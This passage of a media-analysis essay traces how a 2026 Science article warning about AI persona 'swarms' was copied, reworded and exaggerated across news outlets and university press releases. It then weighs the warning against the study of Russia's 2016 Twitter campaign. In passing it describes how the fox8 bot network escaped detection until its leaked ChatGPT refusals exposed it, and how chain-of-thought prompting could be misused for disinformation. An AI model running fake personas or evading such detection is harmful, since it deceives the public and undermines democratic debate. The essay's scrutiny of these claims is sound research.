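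Some sites that repeated the warning quoted press coverage rather than the *Science* article itself. On 28 January the Genetic Literacy Project published an excerpt from Gilbert's story under its own headline about Russian disinformation, *The Russians are coming, the Russians are coming* (2026). The excerpt's quotations from the *Science* article were the ones Gilbert had chosen. FlowingData, a blog about data and graphics, mentioned the *Science* paper on 6 February but quoted only Kunst and Jankowicz, from WIRED.

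The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), a project at the University of Agder in Norway, recorded the warning on the day of publication and cited theguardian.com as its source. This example is more surprising, since both lead authors work in Oslo. The observatory's entry includes the word "consortium" and a call for "swarm scanners", a phrase that does not appear in the printed article.

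Digital Watch's *AI bot swarms emerge as a new threat to democracy* appears to draw on Booth's reporting without crediting it. It mentions accounts that overwhelm people with unverifiable information and encourage neutrality. Those details are not in the *Science* article, but they match what Shen, a Taiwanese politician, told Booth. Instead of attributing them to Shen, Digital Watch presented the first as evidence from "recent elections across Asia" and the second as a warning from researchers.

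Some later stories drew on sources other than WIRED and the Guardian. NDTV's *AI Agents To Invade Social Media, Spread Narratives And Destroy Democracy* quoted the *Science* article directly, but its remarks about an "invasion" with no timeline closely resemble Live Science's. NDTV linked the warning to Moltbook, a new site where AI agents post and humans can only watch. Moltbook is a poor example of the danger because its agents are openly labelled as AI, whereas a swarm's personas would pretend to be people.

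The order of the *Guardian* story also affected which parts of it spread. News feeds often carry only the start of an article and a link. The copy on 1001rss, a site that collects such feeds, stops after two paragraphs, so it mentions the 2028 election, Ressa and the five universities but not Trauthig's doubts. Digital Watch and the Norwegian observatory didn't mention those doubts either.

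## Republication and translation, January to May 2026

Some later stories drew on WIRED and the *Guardian*, and several websites used a press release from the University of British Columbia (UBC). UBC issued the release, *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing*, on 29 January 2026, a week after the *Science* article. It centres on one co-author, the UBC computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown. ScienceDaily republished it on 20 April, and at least one blogger then mistook it for new research.

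### Two versions of the UBC release

UBC published two texts under that title. UBC News, the university's central press service, wrote a short one that quotes only Leyton-Brown, omits the article's proposed safeguards, and ends with the question of whether "we'll spot the invasion before it's too late". UBC's Faculty of Science left out that ending, added quotations from Schroeder and Kunst, and described the safeguards.

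The faculty probably combined the UBC News text with the separate announcement by UBC Computer Science. Its paragraphs about safeguards match the department's almost word for word, and both mistakenly refer to "incidence reports" where the *Science* authors proposed incident reports.

Leyton-Brown's quotation also differs. In the faculty's version, the remark about celebrities begins with "This might sound like a good thing", which UBC News left out. The meaning is much the same, but the omission helps to identify which version a later website copied.

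UBC also distributed the release through EurekAlert, so websites that had never dealt with the university could find it there.

### SciTechDaily, Future Timeline and The Debrief

On 4 February, the popular science site SciTechDaily published *The AI Threat You’ll Never See Coming Is Already Talking to You Online* (2026), which names the University of British Columbia as its author but rewords nearly every sentence of the UBC News version. Where UBC News wrote that AI personas "don't march in the streets or storm the polls", SciTechDaily wrote that they "will not show up at rallies or cast ballots".

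In SciTechDaily's version, the rewriter also added that a swarm can keep its story going as individual accounts come and go, and that its personas can respond quickly to pushback. Both claims are plausible, but neither is in the UBC News text, and the byline would lead a reader to credit them to the university.

The headline is also misleading, because the article concedes that large-scale swarms "have not yet been fully realized". The first reader to comment had noticed commenters on Yahoo and MSN with strange numbers of followers and likes, and concluded that the threat was "already here". Such numbers can have many causes, and the *Science* authors had warned that people would start to suspect real users of being bots.

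Three days later, Future Timeline used the Faculty of Science's version and changed much less. It kept "incidence reports" and all three researchers' quotations, but called the article a "study" and added that full-scale swarms could involve "millions of autonomous agents". The *Science* authors wrote about thousands of personas and millions of small message tests, so the writer may have mixed up the two numbers.

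Chrissy Newton's article for the science and technology site The Debrief, *“Malicious AI Swarms” Could Hijack Democracy*, is based on the UBC News text but also quotes the *Science* article and the essay on Gary Marcus's newsletter. Newton credited the essay to "Dr. Leyton-Brown and his co-author", but Marcus and colleagues wrote it without Leyton-Brown, as the note at the top shows.

UBC News had explained that the technology lets one operator deploy thousands of AI voices. Newton introduced another mistake in rewording this, writing that AI models "can use a single operator" to spread those voices, as if the AI were using the person.

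The wording makes it possible to match each website with the version it used:

| Feature | UBC News | UBC Faculty of Science | SciTechDaily | Future Timeline | The Debrief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This might sound like a good thing" | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Swarms could tilt "the balance of power in democracies" | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schroeder and Kunst quoted from the release | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
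| "Incidence reports" | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Proposed remedies | None | Several | None | Several | Brief, from *Science* |

The choice of version most affected whether readers learned about the proposed defences. Future Timeline's version included real-time monitoring, stronger account verification and simulations. SciTechDaily used the UBC News version, which described the danger but left out the defences.

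All three websites kept UBC's caveat that full-scale swarms were still theoretical, though they worded it differently. UBC had stated it plainly beside its examples of early warning signs, so it was hard to miss.

### ScienceDaily's April posting

ScienceDaily, an American website founded in 1995, publishes mostly press releases from universities, journals and research institutes. Its editors choose a release, often write a new headline and summary, and may shorten or reword the rest. They credit the institution at the end and note that they may have edited the material. They do not normally interview the researchers or ask outsiders for an opinion.

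ScienceDaily posted the UBC material on 20 April, 81 days after the release and 88 days after the *Science* article. The site puts its own posting date at the top of a page and the reference to the original research at the bottom. That reference usually gives the year, volume and page, but not the day, so a reader who checked it would see "2026" and could not tell that the news was three months old.

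The release was also easy to reuse because little in it could go out of date. UBC called the paper "new" and the personas a "new breed", and wrote that "the next election" could be the proving ground. It did not say which election, so readers in both January and April could take this to mean the next vote in their own country.

Anyone who counted stories by date would see reposts of an old release as new interest in the subject, although there had been no new research. Reposting an old release isn't dishonest, and the warning was still relevant in April.

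### What followed in May

h-ludens' *AI Swarms and Democracy*, an English-language post on the Korean blogging service Tistory, is the clearest case of a writer mistaking the April posting for news. It was online by 10 May and treated the ScienceDaily item as that week's news. It also gave the number of authors as 21 instead of 22. The blogger may have taken that figure from the early preprint, which had 21 authors, or may have miscounted.

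UBC had written in general terms about AI voices that "talk like locals". The blogger h-ludens gave specific examples, imagining fake accounts posing as Ohio mechanics, Filipino nurses and Indonesian students. These illustrate how one swarm could adopt different identities for different audiences, and are not cases that researchers had found. The blogger also advised people to look for patterns of coordination across accounts, because trying to spot individual fakes is a losing battle.

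The blog that reposted the *Science* abstract on 6 May cannot have taken it from the UBC release, which does not include it. SINTEF's *Scientific Sense* (2026) records a podcast conversation between Schroeder and the host Gill Eapen on 1 May, and CXOTalk published its interview with Schroeder and Kunst on 4 May. The ScienceDaily posting might have prompted either invitation, but there is no evidence that it did, and hosts often book guests weeks ahead.

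A Blogspot site soon reposted CXOTalk's written introduction to the interview, including the claim that swarms had become a "documented reality". A podcast directory wrote that swarms "are now considered the most dangerous influence weapons ever created", without saying by whom. Its description closely matches the host's introduction to the episode.

The April posting gave the UBC text some new readers, but there is little evidence that it led to wider republication. Only one of these May items can be traced to ScienceDaily.

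### Other rewrites in English

Filippo Menczer, the co-author who studies coordinated accounts, also wrote an essay, which the South African technology site Stuff republished on 17 February as *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026). He argued that even if fact-checkers debunked every claim a swarm made, its "chorus of independent-sounding voices" could still make radical ideas look normal and increase hostility towards other groups. He saw no single solution but thought that laws giving researchers access to platform data would be a good start.

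Stuff's readers got the argument from someone who helped write the article, with a reason for each claim. A rewritten press release is quicker to read, but whoever rewrites it may not know which details matter.

The technology site Notebookcheck published its own summary on 16 February. Like the press release shared by several universities, it described an "international research team" and the "fusion" of language models with other systems, so the writer probably used a version of that release. Notebookcheck also wrote that the faking of public consensus "might have already been happening". There is no sign that it interviewed an author.

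The Jerusalem Post seems to have relied on Live Science. It wrote that swarms could soon "invade" social media and harass real users, and it compared people's wish to agree with others to following a herd. Live Science had combined the same ideas in its headline and summary. The Post called the article a "new peer-reviewed study", which could lead readers to expect an experiment.

### German coverage

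The University of Konstanz, where David Garcia works, posted its press release in German and English on idw, a service that distributes research news to German-speaking journalists. This gave German reporters a local expert and quotations they could use without translation.

The technology site heise online published an article that closely followed this release. It introduced Garcia before the other authors and described Kunst, who jointly led the work, only as "a co-author". It repeated Garcia's call for research on groups of AI agents but included no quotes from its own interviews. It also described how someone could misuse chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning in steps, to build a human-sounding argument for a falsehood.

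Heise then published the article in English, using translation software and an editor, so part of the text had gone from English into German and back. The University of Konstanz had used the name "AI Influence Observatory" in its English release but dropped it from the German one. Heise's English version therefore had "distributed observation centers", a phrase readers could not have used to search for the authors' proposal.

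osna.fm's *Coordinated Bots Threaten Online Consensus and Democratic Debate* may have come about in a similar way. This English-language item refers to "copy-and-paste bots", as the German release does, whereas the universities' English releases had "copy-paste bots". It also follows the Konstanz release in its description of AI fleets that infiltrate groups and create an illusion of consensus. A translation from German is the simplest explanation, but a writer working from the English release could have made the same small change.

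### Czech, Slovene, Spanish and Norwegian coverage

The Czech public news channel ČT24 covered the warning on 25 February under a headline that translates as "AI swarms may subvert democracies, researchers warn". SINTEF lists the piece as an interview but describes it only as "coverage", so it is unclear whether Schroeder spoke to the channel.

An interview with Bloomberg Adria, which covers business news in Slovenia and neighbouring countries, is better documented. SINTEF's record, *Thilo Schroeder* (2026), describes a video interview on 17 March about AI agents, polarisation and democratic decisions. The Slovene title refers to "AI agents", not swarms, so a search for the Slovene term for "AI swarms" could easily miss it.

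Schroeder gave a Spanish-language interview to Juan Sebastián Gómez and Juan Pancorbo Bago of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle on 23 June, according to *Deutsche Welle interview on cyborg propaganda and AI swarms* (2026). In cyborg propaganda, real people post messages that an AI system has written or coordinated. Checking that every account belongs to a human would not stop such a campaign, because it would not depend on invented people.

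Both lead authors are based in Norway, but the article received little visible coverage there. Between January and May, the main Norwegian item was an English-language announcement by BI Norwegian Business School, Kunst's employer.

In July the science news site forskning.no published a longer Norwegian text by SINTEF, *Advarer mot påvirkning fra ondsinnede KI-svermer* (2026), on its partner pages. The introduction quotes a warning that the lack of access to information about technology platforms has itself become a threat.

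Science Norway published the English version and labelled it as SINTEF content. The text describes swarms "unleashed by political leaders", which is close to the opening of the *Guardian* story. SINTEF had also credited the *Guardian* for one of Schroeder's quotations in June. Norwegian readers may therefore have read about a Norwegian-led warning partly in wording taken from a British newspaper.

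### SINTEF's publication list as an index

SINTEF's public list of its researchers' publications and media appearances includes interviews that would otherwise be hard to find, such as the one with Bloomberg Adria. But the list's "interview" label is unreliable, because SINTEF applies it to both the WIRED story and AAAS's own press release.

SINTEF lists the Live Science story twice, once under the correct date of 28 January 2026 and once mistakenly under 28 December 2026. A count of SINTEF's entries would therefore include at least one duplicate.

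SINTEF's short descriptions are often more informative than the labels. SINTEF explicitly describes the Radio Ecoshock and Bloomberg Adria items as interviews, but it mentions only "coverage" for the American site StudyFinds, which published *AI Armies That Never Sleep Are Faking Grassroots Movements, Threatening Democracy* (2026) on 30 January.

SINTEF's entry *How AI swarms manipulate public opinion and how to fend them off* (2026) records an interview on 24 March but does not name the outlet, and gives the language as "Other". The interview may still have been in English, since SINTEF uses the same label for the English-language Radio Ecoshock. The entry lists SINTEF, BI and the University of Oslo as affiliations, so Kunst probably took part alongside Schroeder.

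The list also favours Schroeder, because SINTEF has reason to record his appearances but not Maria Ressa's or Audrey Tang's. The source of the records may partly explain why all the interviews in the table below featured Schroeder or Kunst.

### Whether a local co-author brought coverage

If a local co-author made coverage more likely, the warning should have appeared more often in the eight countries where the authors work. Germany fits this idea best, because Garcia's university wrote a German release, and at least one German newsroom used it and put Garcia first.

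Meeyoung Cha also works in Germany, and the Max Planck Society quoted Cha in its release, but heise chose the text featuring Garcia. Having a co-author in Germany probably mattered less than having a ready-made German text on a service that reporters use.

Canada fits this pattern less well. Websites reused UBC's material more than any other institution's, but the copies appeared mainly on American and British sites. Radio Ecoshock, a Canadian programme, interviewed Schroeder rather than Leyton-Brown. Both lead authors were based in Norway, but a search found no independent news report there from those five months.

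Outlets also covered the article in countries where no author's institution is based, including Czechia, Slovenia, Israel, India and South Africa. They could interview Schroeder by video or rewrite an English story instead of finding a local expert.

The evidence is too weak to show whether Tang brought coverage in Taiwan, Ressa in the Philippines, or Cha in South Korea, where Cha worked before moving to Germany. The Korean-hosted blog post drew on UBC's release through ScienceDaily, so it does not show that Cha attracted Korean attention. A search for English words would rarely find coverage in Chinese or Korean. Much of the Philippine press publishes in English, so the lack of a Philippine story among the results is slightly more surprising, but it does not prove that there was none.

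### Original reporting and copies

The table lists the main coverage from January to May 2026, with confirmed interviews first. "Early 2026" is a date estimated from an item's content. "No sign" means the text contains no evidence of an interview, although the writer could have spoken to an author without quoting them.

| Outlet | Country | Language | Date in 2026 | Main source | Interviewed an author? |
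|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | US | English | 22 January | Own reporting | Yes |
| The *Guardian* | UK | English | 22 January | Own reporting | Yes |
| Live Science | US | English | 28 January | Own reporting | Yes |
| Radio Ecoshock | Canada | English | 11 February | Interview | Yes |
| Bloomberg Adria | Slovenia and neighbours | Slovene title | 17 March | Interview | Yes |
| Scientific Sense | US | English | 1 May | Interview | Yes |
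| CXOTalk | US | English | 4 May | Interview | Yes |
| StudyFinds | US | English | 30 January | Unclear | Unclear |
| ČT24 | Czechia | Czech | 25 February | Unclear | Unclear |
| Unnamed outlet | Unknown | Unknown | 24 March | Unclear | Probably |
| heise online | Germany | German, English | Early 2026 | Konstanz release | No sign |
| osna.fm | Germany | English | Early 2026 | Konstanz release | No sign |
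| The Jerusalem Post | Israel | English | Early 2026 | Probably Live Science | No sign |
| SciTechDaily | US | English | 4 February | UBC News | No sign |
| Future Timeline | UK | English | 7 February | UBC Faculty of Science | No sign |
| The Debrief | US | English | Early 2026 | UBC News and Marcus's newsletter | No sign |
| Notebookcheck | Austria | English | 16 February | Probably a shared university release | No sign |
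| Stuff | South Africa | English | 17 February | Menczer's essay | No, an author wrote it |
| ScienceDaily | US | English | 20 April | UBC release | No sign |
| h-ludens | South Korea (blog host) | English | By 10 May | ScienceDaily | No sign |
| Blogspot copy | Unknown | English | May | CXOTalk | No |

Of these 21 items, seven are confirmed original interviews or reports, eleven are copies or rewrites, and three are unclear. Six more items from the same period are also copies or rewrites: the Genetic Literacy Project and FlowingData posts based on WIRED, the Norwegian observatory's entry and the Digital Watch story based on the *Guardian*, NDTV's story, and the blog that reposted the abstract. That makes 17 copies or rewrites and seven confirmed originals, or ten originals if all three unclear items were original.

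John Naughton's column is in neither group because he added an argument but did no interviews. The counts also leave out the universities' own announcements, automatic news feeds and podcast directories.

Five of the 17 copies go back to UBC, including the one on h-ludens, which took the text from ScienceDaily. Three appear to come from the Konstanz release or the text that several universities shared. Two each came from WIRED, the *Guardian* and Live Science, and one each from CXOTalk, Menczer's essay and the *Science* abstract.

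These are minimum figures, and they don't measure readership, since a story in the *Guardian* and a post on a small blog each count as one. Searches for the Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Norwegian and Czech terms for "AI swarms" returned almost only English pages, and the counts include no searches in Italian, Korean, Chinese, Japanese, Indonesian or Filipino. These limits partly explain the large share of English items in the table.

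## How the claims changed between the paper and its coverage

Nearly every outlet reported the article's main idea, that one operator could use AI personas to fake public agreement. The outlets differed on whether swarms of these personas exist, when they might arrive, how hard they would be to detect and what AI has already done to elections. The authors and their universities made some of the largest changes to the claims before any reporter was involved. The table compares five claims.

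| Claim | *Science* article | Releases and essays | News coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "a disruptive threat is emerging" | UBC News: "remain theoretical"; Marcus and colleagues: "now emerging" | Naughton's headline: "are mass-producing credible misinformation" |
| Timing | "The next few years" | UBC News: "the next election" | *Guardian*: the 2028 US presidential election |
| Proving ground | Elections may test "democratic AI governance" | UBC News: "the proving ground for this technology" | The Debrief: "a veritable proving ground for these technologies" |
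| Detection | "imperfect fingerprints" | Max Planck Society: "far more difficult to detect" | WIRED's summary line: "virtually impossible to detect" |
| Past effect | 2024 campaigns "saw deepfakes" | UBC News: deepfakes "influenced recent election debates" | The Debrief: "demonstrated the ability to influence" them |

### Whether swarms already exist

"Emerging" can mean that something has begun to appear or only that it is on its way. The *Science* authors never specify which they mean, and they don't say plainly anywhere in the four pages that nobody had confirmed a swarm. UBC News attributed to Leyton-Brown the statement that full-scale swarms "remain theoretical". That is more useful to a general reader than anything in the article on this point, although it slightly overstates what was known. As Live Science reported, swarms would be hard to detect, so nobody knew whether operators had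 already deployed some.

Two weeks after the UBC release, Filippo Menczer contradicted his *Science* co-author in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* (2026), the Conversation essay that Stuff later republished. He wrote that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that his team's evidence suggested these tactics were already in use.

Menczer's evidence was fox8, a network of more than a thousand Twitter bots that his group found in mid-2023. The bots promoted cryptocurrency scams and used ChatGPT to hold realistic conversations with one another and with people, which led the platform's ranking system to show their posts more widely. This is good evidence that operators were using language models to run fake accounts that talked to each other. But Menczer does not describe the bots remembering past events, adjusting to people's reactions or working on other platforms, so fox8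 does not meet the article's definition of a swarm.

Marcus and colleagues also wrote as if swarms already existed. They said "This is not hypothetical" and cited the Russian bot farm, which doesn't meet several of the same conditions. BI Norwegian Business School wrote that the authors argue "we have moved" from simple bots to swarms.

The *Science* article says that "AI-supported election interference is no longer hypothetical", referring to deepfakes and fabricated news outlets. It also says "This threat is not theoretical" about the contamination of AI training data. Some of the coverage applied the second phrase to swarms.

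The University of Konstanz kept the statement that the threat is already being observed in the right place, directly after a sentence on contaminated training data. osna.fm, which seems to have worked from the Konstanz text, started a new paragraph with "The threat is already being observed" and then defined a swarm, so most readers would assume that researchers had observed swarms.

ScienceBlog's *The Rise of the AI Swarms* went further. It described armies of personas that argue and adapt, then added "This isn't just a theory" and offered the pro-Kremlin Pravda network as proof. But Pravda is a set of websites that copy articles for web crawlers, and it doesn't need personas that talk to anyone. ScienceBlog also credited Schroeder and Bostrom with analysing the network, but the *Science* authors mention an "analysis" without naming who did it or presenting it as their own.

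The *Observer* headline is the strongest version of the claim. In the column, Naughton mostly described a scenario, writing that AI "will enable" swarms and that they "may be capable" of engineering consensus. He also wrote that the next escalation "is now upon us", so the headline had some basis.

The October paper on Africa, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, is much clearer than the January article. Its abstract describes the paper as a forward-looking risk analysis and states that it does not claim autonomous swarms already operate in Africa at scale. A similar statement in the January article would have made several of these mistakes less likely.

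### When the danger might arrive

The *Science* authors describe "the next few years" as time to prepare, "an opportunity to proactively manage" the problem, and they give no date for the arrival of swarms. The coverage presented those same years as the period in which to expect an attack.

In the BI release, Schroeder stayed close to the original meaning, saying the next few years would be "decisive" in whether people succeeded in combating AI-driven influence operations. The *Guardian* specified an election in 2028. UBC News referred to "the next election" and added a subheading in which "UBC experts" warned that the next major test "may arrive sooner than expected". The UBC release quotes only one UBC expert and doesn't say when the test was expected.

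Live Science and NDTV noted the lack of a timeline, but their headlines were less cautious. Live Science wrote in its headline that swarms "will invade social media", but used "could soon invade" in its first sentence.

Kunst told Live Science that the authors were warning "with a reasonable certainty" about a future development, but he told UBC that "we're not predicting outcomes". The two statements are compatible if he was fairly sure that swarms would come but unsure what they would do. The Jerusalem Post printed the first and Future Timeline the second, so their readers could get quite different ideas of how confident he was.

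### The reversal of "proving ground"

The *Science* article ends with its most hopeful sentence. The authors write that if societies commit to measurement, safeguards and shared oversight, upcoming elections "could even become a proving ground for" democratic AI governance, rather than a setback for it.

UBC wrote in its release, "Researchers say the next election could be the proving ground for this technology." "This technology" refers to AI personas, so in UBC's version the election becomes a test of the attack. UBC also dropped the paper's condition about safeguards and referred to one election instead of several.

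The simplest explanation is that somebody remembered the striking phrase and applied it to the wrong thing. But "proving ground" is a common expression, and Leyton-Brown may have used it independently when talking to the press office. The line isn't in the UBC Computer Science announcement, but it is in the longer release from UBC's Faculty of Science, which suggests that it came from the UBC News text.

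Future Timeline repeated the sentence word for word. The Debrief reworded it as a warning from researchers that the next major election could become "a focal point" and a proving ground for "these technologies". By then the sentence had been rewritten twice, and readers could not tell from the wording that the original was about governance.

The authors did not write the new sentence, and the change turned their one optimistic prediction into another threat. The new claim is plausible, since the authors do fear that swarms will interfere with elections, and an operator might well use an election as a test. UBC News had also left out the proposed remedies, so its readers had no sign that the authors thought elections could go well.

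### How hard swarms would be to find

The *Science* authors call patterns of unlikely coordination "the imperfect fingerprints of inauthentic swarms", and their first proposed defence is to scan platforms for these patterns. Scanning would be pointless if swarms were virtually impossible to detect.

Much of the confusion comes from treating the detection of single accounts and of groups of accounts as the same task. If a single account's posts are good enough, it may be nearly impossible to tell whether the account belongs to a person. Finding a group of accounts that behave too much alike can be easier, because the analyst has far more evidence.

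Suppose two unconnected members of the town forum have a 1 in 20 chance of replying to the same thread within the same ten minutes on any given day. The chance of this happening on five given days in a row is (1/20)⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. If dozens of accounts keep doing this, an analyst has reason to investigate them even if every post sounds human. The pattern is an imperfect sign of coordination, because two friends, or two people who receive the same notification, would also reply together more often than chance predicts.

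Menczer's experience with fox8 illustrates both tasks. Neither his group's bot-detection program, Botometer, nor AI models trained to recognise AI-written text could distinguish the accounts from human ones. The researchers found the network because its programmers had carelessly let some bots post ChatGPT's refusals, including its explanation that a request violated OpenAI's content policy. Menczer acknowledges that a more careful operator would have filtered these out. He still expects that accounts with a shared goal will often be detectable from their timing and the way their stories develop.

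WIRED's summary line did not distinguish between outsiders and the company that runs the site. One reason Kunst gave in the story, the lack of platform data, applies only to outsiders, so "virtually impossible" may be a fair description for a university laboratory but a poor one for the company.

The Max Planck Society wrote that swarms produce varied posts that move "in lockstep", "making them far more difficult to detect". Varied posts do make detection harder, but moving in lockstep makes it easier, because coordination detectors are designed to find that pattern.

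The Jerusalem Post strengthened the claims when it rewrote a Live Science story. Live Science had reported that swarms would be "difficult to detect", and the Post called them "virtually undetectable". The Post also raised the possible size of a swarm from "even a million" agents to "even millions". The *Science* authors had written of thousands of personas.

### What deepfakes did in 2024

One sentence in the *Science* article states that the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States "saw deepfakes" and that fabricated news outlets "now influence debates". UBC News combined these claims, writing that both deepfakes and fabricated outlets had "influenced recent election debates" in the four countries, although the original sentence attributed influence only to the outlets.

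UBC attributed the sentence to Leyton-Brown, who may have believed that the deepfakes had an effect, but the article gives no evidence that they did. Even its milder claim about fabricated outlets has no reference, and influencing a debate could mean little more than giving people something to argue about.

UBC Computer Science had been more careful, writing that deepfakes had spread in campaigns "to influence elections", which describes what their makers wanted. The Faculty of Science used the UBC News wording in its combined release, and Future Timeline copied it. The Debrief then wrote that deepfakes and fabricated outlets "have already demonstrated the ability to influence" electoral debates, which sounds like a test result.

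Researchers would have to compare people who saw a deepfake with similar people who did not to measure such an effect. The article cites a broadly similar measurement, the study that found no detectable effect from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign. UBC News, Future Timeline and The Debrief did not mention that result. Marcus and colleagues did, but they wrote that the effects "were hard to detect", which could suggest that there were some.

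ScienceBlog misunderstood a figure about the Russian campaign when it wrote that the operation needed hundreds of people "just to reach a tiny fraction of users". In the Science article, 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content. Exposure was highly concentrated, but the other 99% could still have seen the remaining 30%.

heise online made a smaller change of the same sort. It reported that people often rate AI-generated misinformation as "more credible" than human texts, where the *Science* authors had written "more human-like". People can easily think that a person wrote something and still not believe it.

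### Wrong labels and wrong names

Several outlets called the Policy Forum a study. Future Timeline called it "a new study", The Jerusalem Post called it "a new peer-reviewed study", and osna.fm wrote that the authors had published "their findings". NDTV wrote "Study Warns" in its headline but "policy forum paper" in the text. Even CXOTalk, which interviewed both lead authors, introduced the article as a "22-author study".

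Calling the article "peer-reviewed" may be correct, but "study" suggests that someone observed swarms or ran an experiment on them. UBC News, the Max Planck Society and The Debrief identified it as a Policy Forum, and Live Science called it a "commentary", which is probably the clearest word for readers who don't know the journal. ScienceBlog also labelled it correctly but made other mistakes.

Chrissy Newton's article in The Debrief mistakenly credited Leyton-Brown for the essay by Schroeder, Marcus and Kunst. UBC News had named only Leyton-Brown, so Newton may have assumed that Leyton-Brown had helped write any text about the paper attributed to "the authors".

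The same Debrief article reported that full-scale swarms were still theoretical, while the essay refers to "Today's swarms, now emerging". Different co-authors disagreed on this point, but someone who read both pieces could conclude that Leyton-Brown had said both things.

NDTV changed the meaning of a quotation by cutting it short. The *Science* authors wrote that because the harms stem from design, commercial incentives and governance, they would prioritize interventions at several points. NDTV put a full stop after "governance", inside the quotation marks. The remaining fragment seems to explain why swarms threaten democracy, but in the paper it explained the authors' choice of remedies.

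### Coverage as careful as the article

Some coverage was more cautious than the article's first paragraph, where the authors write that swarms "are capable of" coordinating autonomously and that "they threaten democracy". The press office at City St George's, University of London, wrote in *AI swarms could fake public consensus, quietly distort democracy* that language models and multi-agent systems "could enable" swarms, which "could be harder to detect". It also identified the article as a Policy Forum in the opening sentence.

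The *Guardian* included an outside expert who doubted that campaigns would adopt the technology soon, a view unlikely to appear in a four-page argument by people who agree with one another. The newspaper's 2028 date was firmer than anything in the *Science* article, but the expert's doubt gave readers who finished the story a reason to question that date.

CXOTalk praised the authors for separating what is "empirically established" from what remains uncertain, but on the same page it described swarms as a "documented reality".

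### Research on exaggeration in science news

Exaggeration in press releases is common. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined 462 releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the original journal articles and with the 668 resulting news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the corresponding claim in the journal article.

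| Type of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The change to the deepfake claim resembles the second type, because UBC News turned something that happened during campaigns into a cause of what people debated. Future Timeline and The Debrief, which both used UBC's material, repeated the stronger claim, as Sumner and colleagues would lead us to expect.

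The press releases account less well for the claims about whether swarms can be detected and whether they already exist. WIRED's summary line and the *Observer* headline were stronger than the releases, so the news organisations probably strengthened those claims themselves. Marcus and colleagues were addressing readers directly, without a press officer, when they called swarms "now emerging".

The university releases were not unusually bad. UBC issued three texts, and BI, Konstanz, City St George's and the Max Planck Society each issued one. Four of the seven clearly went beyond the article on at least one point: the BI and Max Planck releases, and the two UBC releases with the deepfake claim. This 57% share can't be seriously compared with the lower figures in the table, because each of those covers only one type of exaggeration and seven releases about one article are too few.

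Sumner and colleagues observed press releases without changing them, so they could not prove that exaggerated releases caused exaggerated news. Press officers and journalists may each have been prone to overstate the same research. Rachel Adams and colleagues tested whether changing releases changed the news in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), a randomised trial with 312 releases from nine press offices. They suggested making the headline and main claim match the strength of the evidence, adding a plain statement about whether the research could show cause and effect, both changes, or neither.

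The press offices did not always accept the changes, and some releases in the comparison group were already carefully worded. When the researchers compared the groups as assigned, news headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time with the first change and 52% without it. When they compared releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60% and 32%. This second comparison was not randomized, so the larger difference may partly reflect other ways in which press offices that accept careful wording differ from those that refuse it.

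Overstatement can affect what readers believe. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* (2019), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues gave 900 patients and carers news stories about medical treatments. Half read the original story, which overstated the benefits, and half read a version without the overstatement. The first group rated the likely benefit about two points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody has run a similar trial with stories about AI swarms, and people may react differently to a threat than to a possible cure.

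Adams and colleagues found no sign that caution reduces a press release's news coverage, as 55% of releases were covered whether or not they were assigned the more accurate headline and claim. UBC's experience is consistent with that result. It stated plainly in its release that swarms were theoretical, and three websites still used the release.

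## Whether later evidence supports the warning, and what it led to

By the autumn of 2026, US officials and platforms had described several campaigns in which AI agents ran fake accounts with little human help. Some of these came closer to meeting the *Science* article's definition of a swarm than anything publicly confirmed in January. There is still very little evidence that such campaigns change people's opinions, and the best-known study of an earlier campaign found no sign that it changed them.

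### What the study of Russia's 2016 campaign measured

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 election and collected the posts in their feeds. They could check whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their opinions or votes differently from everyone else. They counted potential exposure, which includes posts a person may have scrolled past without reading.

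About 70% of the respondents had at least one post from a foreign influence campaign in their feeds between April and November, and most of those posts were Russian. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

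Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. The campaign therefore mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump, the candidate it was trying to help. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The *Science* article describes the main figure loosely, stating that 1% of users "saw 70% of its content". Eady and colleagues counted exposures, so posts shown to the top 1% could also have been shown to other users, but the article's wording could mean that nobody else saw them.

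The study has limits as evidence against the swarm warning. In this sample, 1% is about 15 people, too few to reveal much about what happens to someone whose feed is full of propaganda. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to see Russian posts. Their result is much better evidence about the average voter than about a small community that an operator targets.

### How well the authors' reply holds up

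In the *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues accept the result but think it shows limits of human labour that AI could remove.

More labour would not necessarily have helped in 2016, though. If the average feed had contained ten times as many Russian posts, or 40 a day, posts from news media and politicians would still have outnumbered them by more than three to one. Eady and colleagues found that 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds. Most of the accounts reached almost nobody, so an operator who added more could just have had more accounts that nobody saw.

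The authors also answer that a false consensus works differently from direct persuasion, because people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. The 2016 study gives some reason to doubt this. By election day, 75–80% of the exposures came through retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that the respondents had chosen to follow, so the Russian posts often came with a familiar account's endorsement. The researchers still detected no effect.

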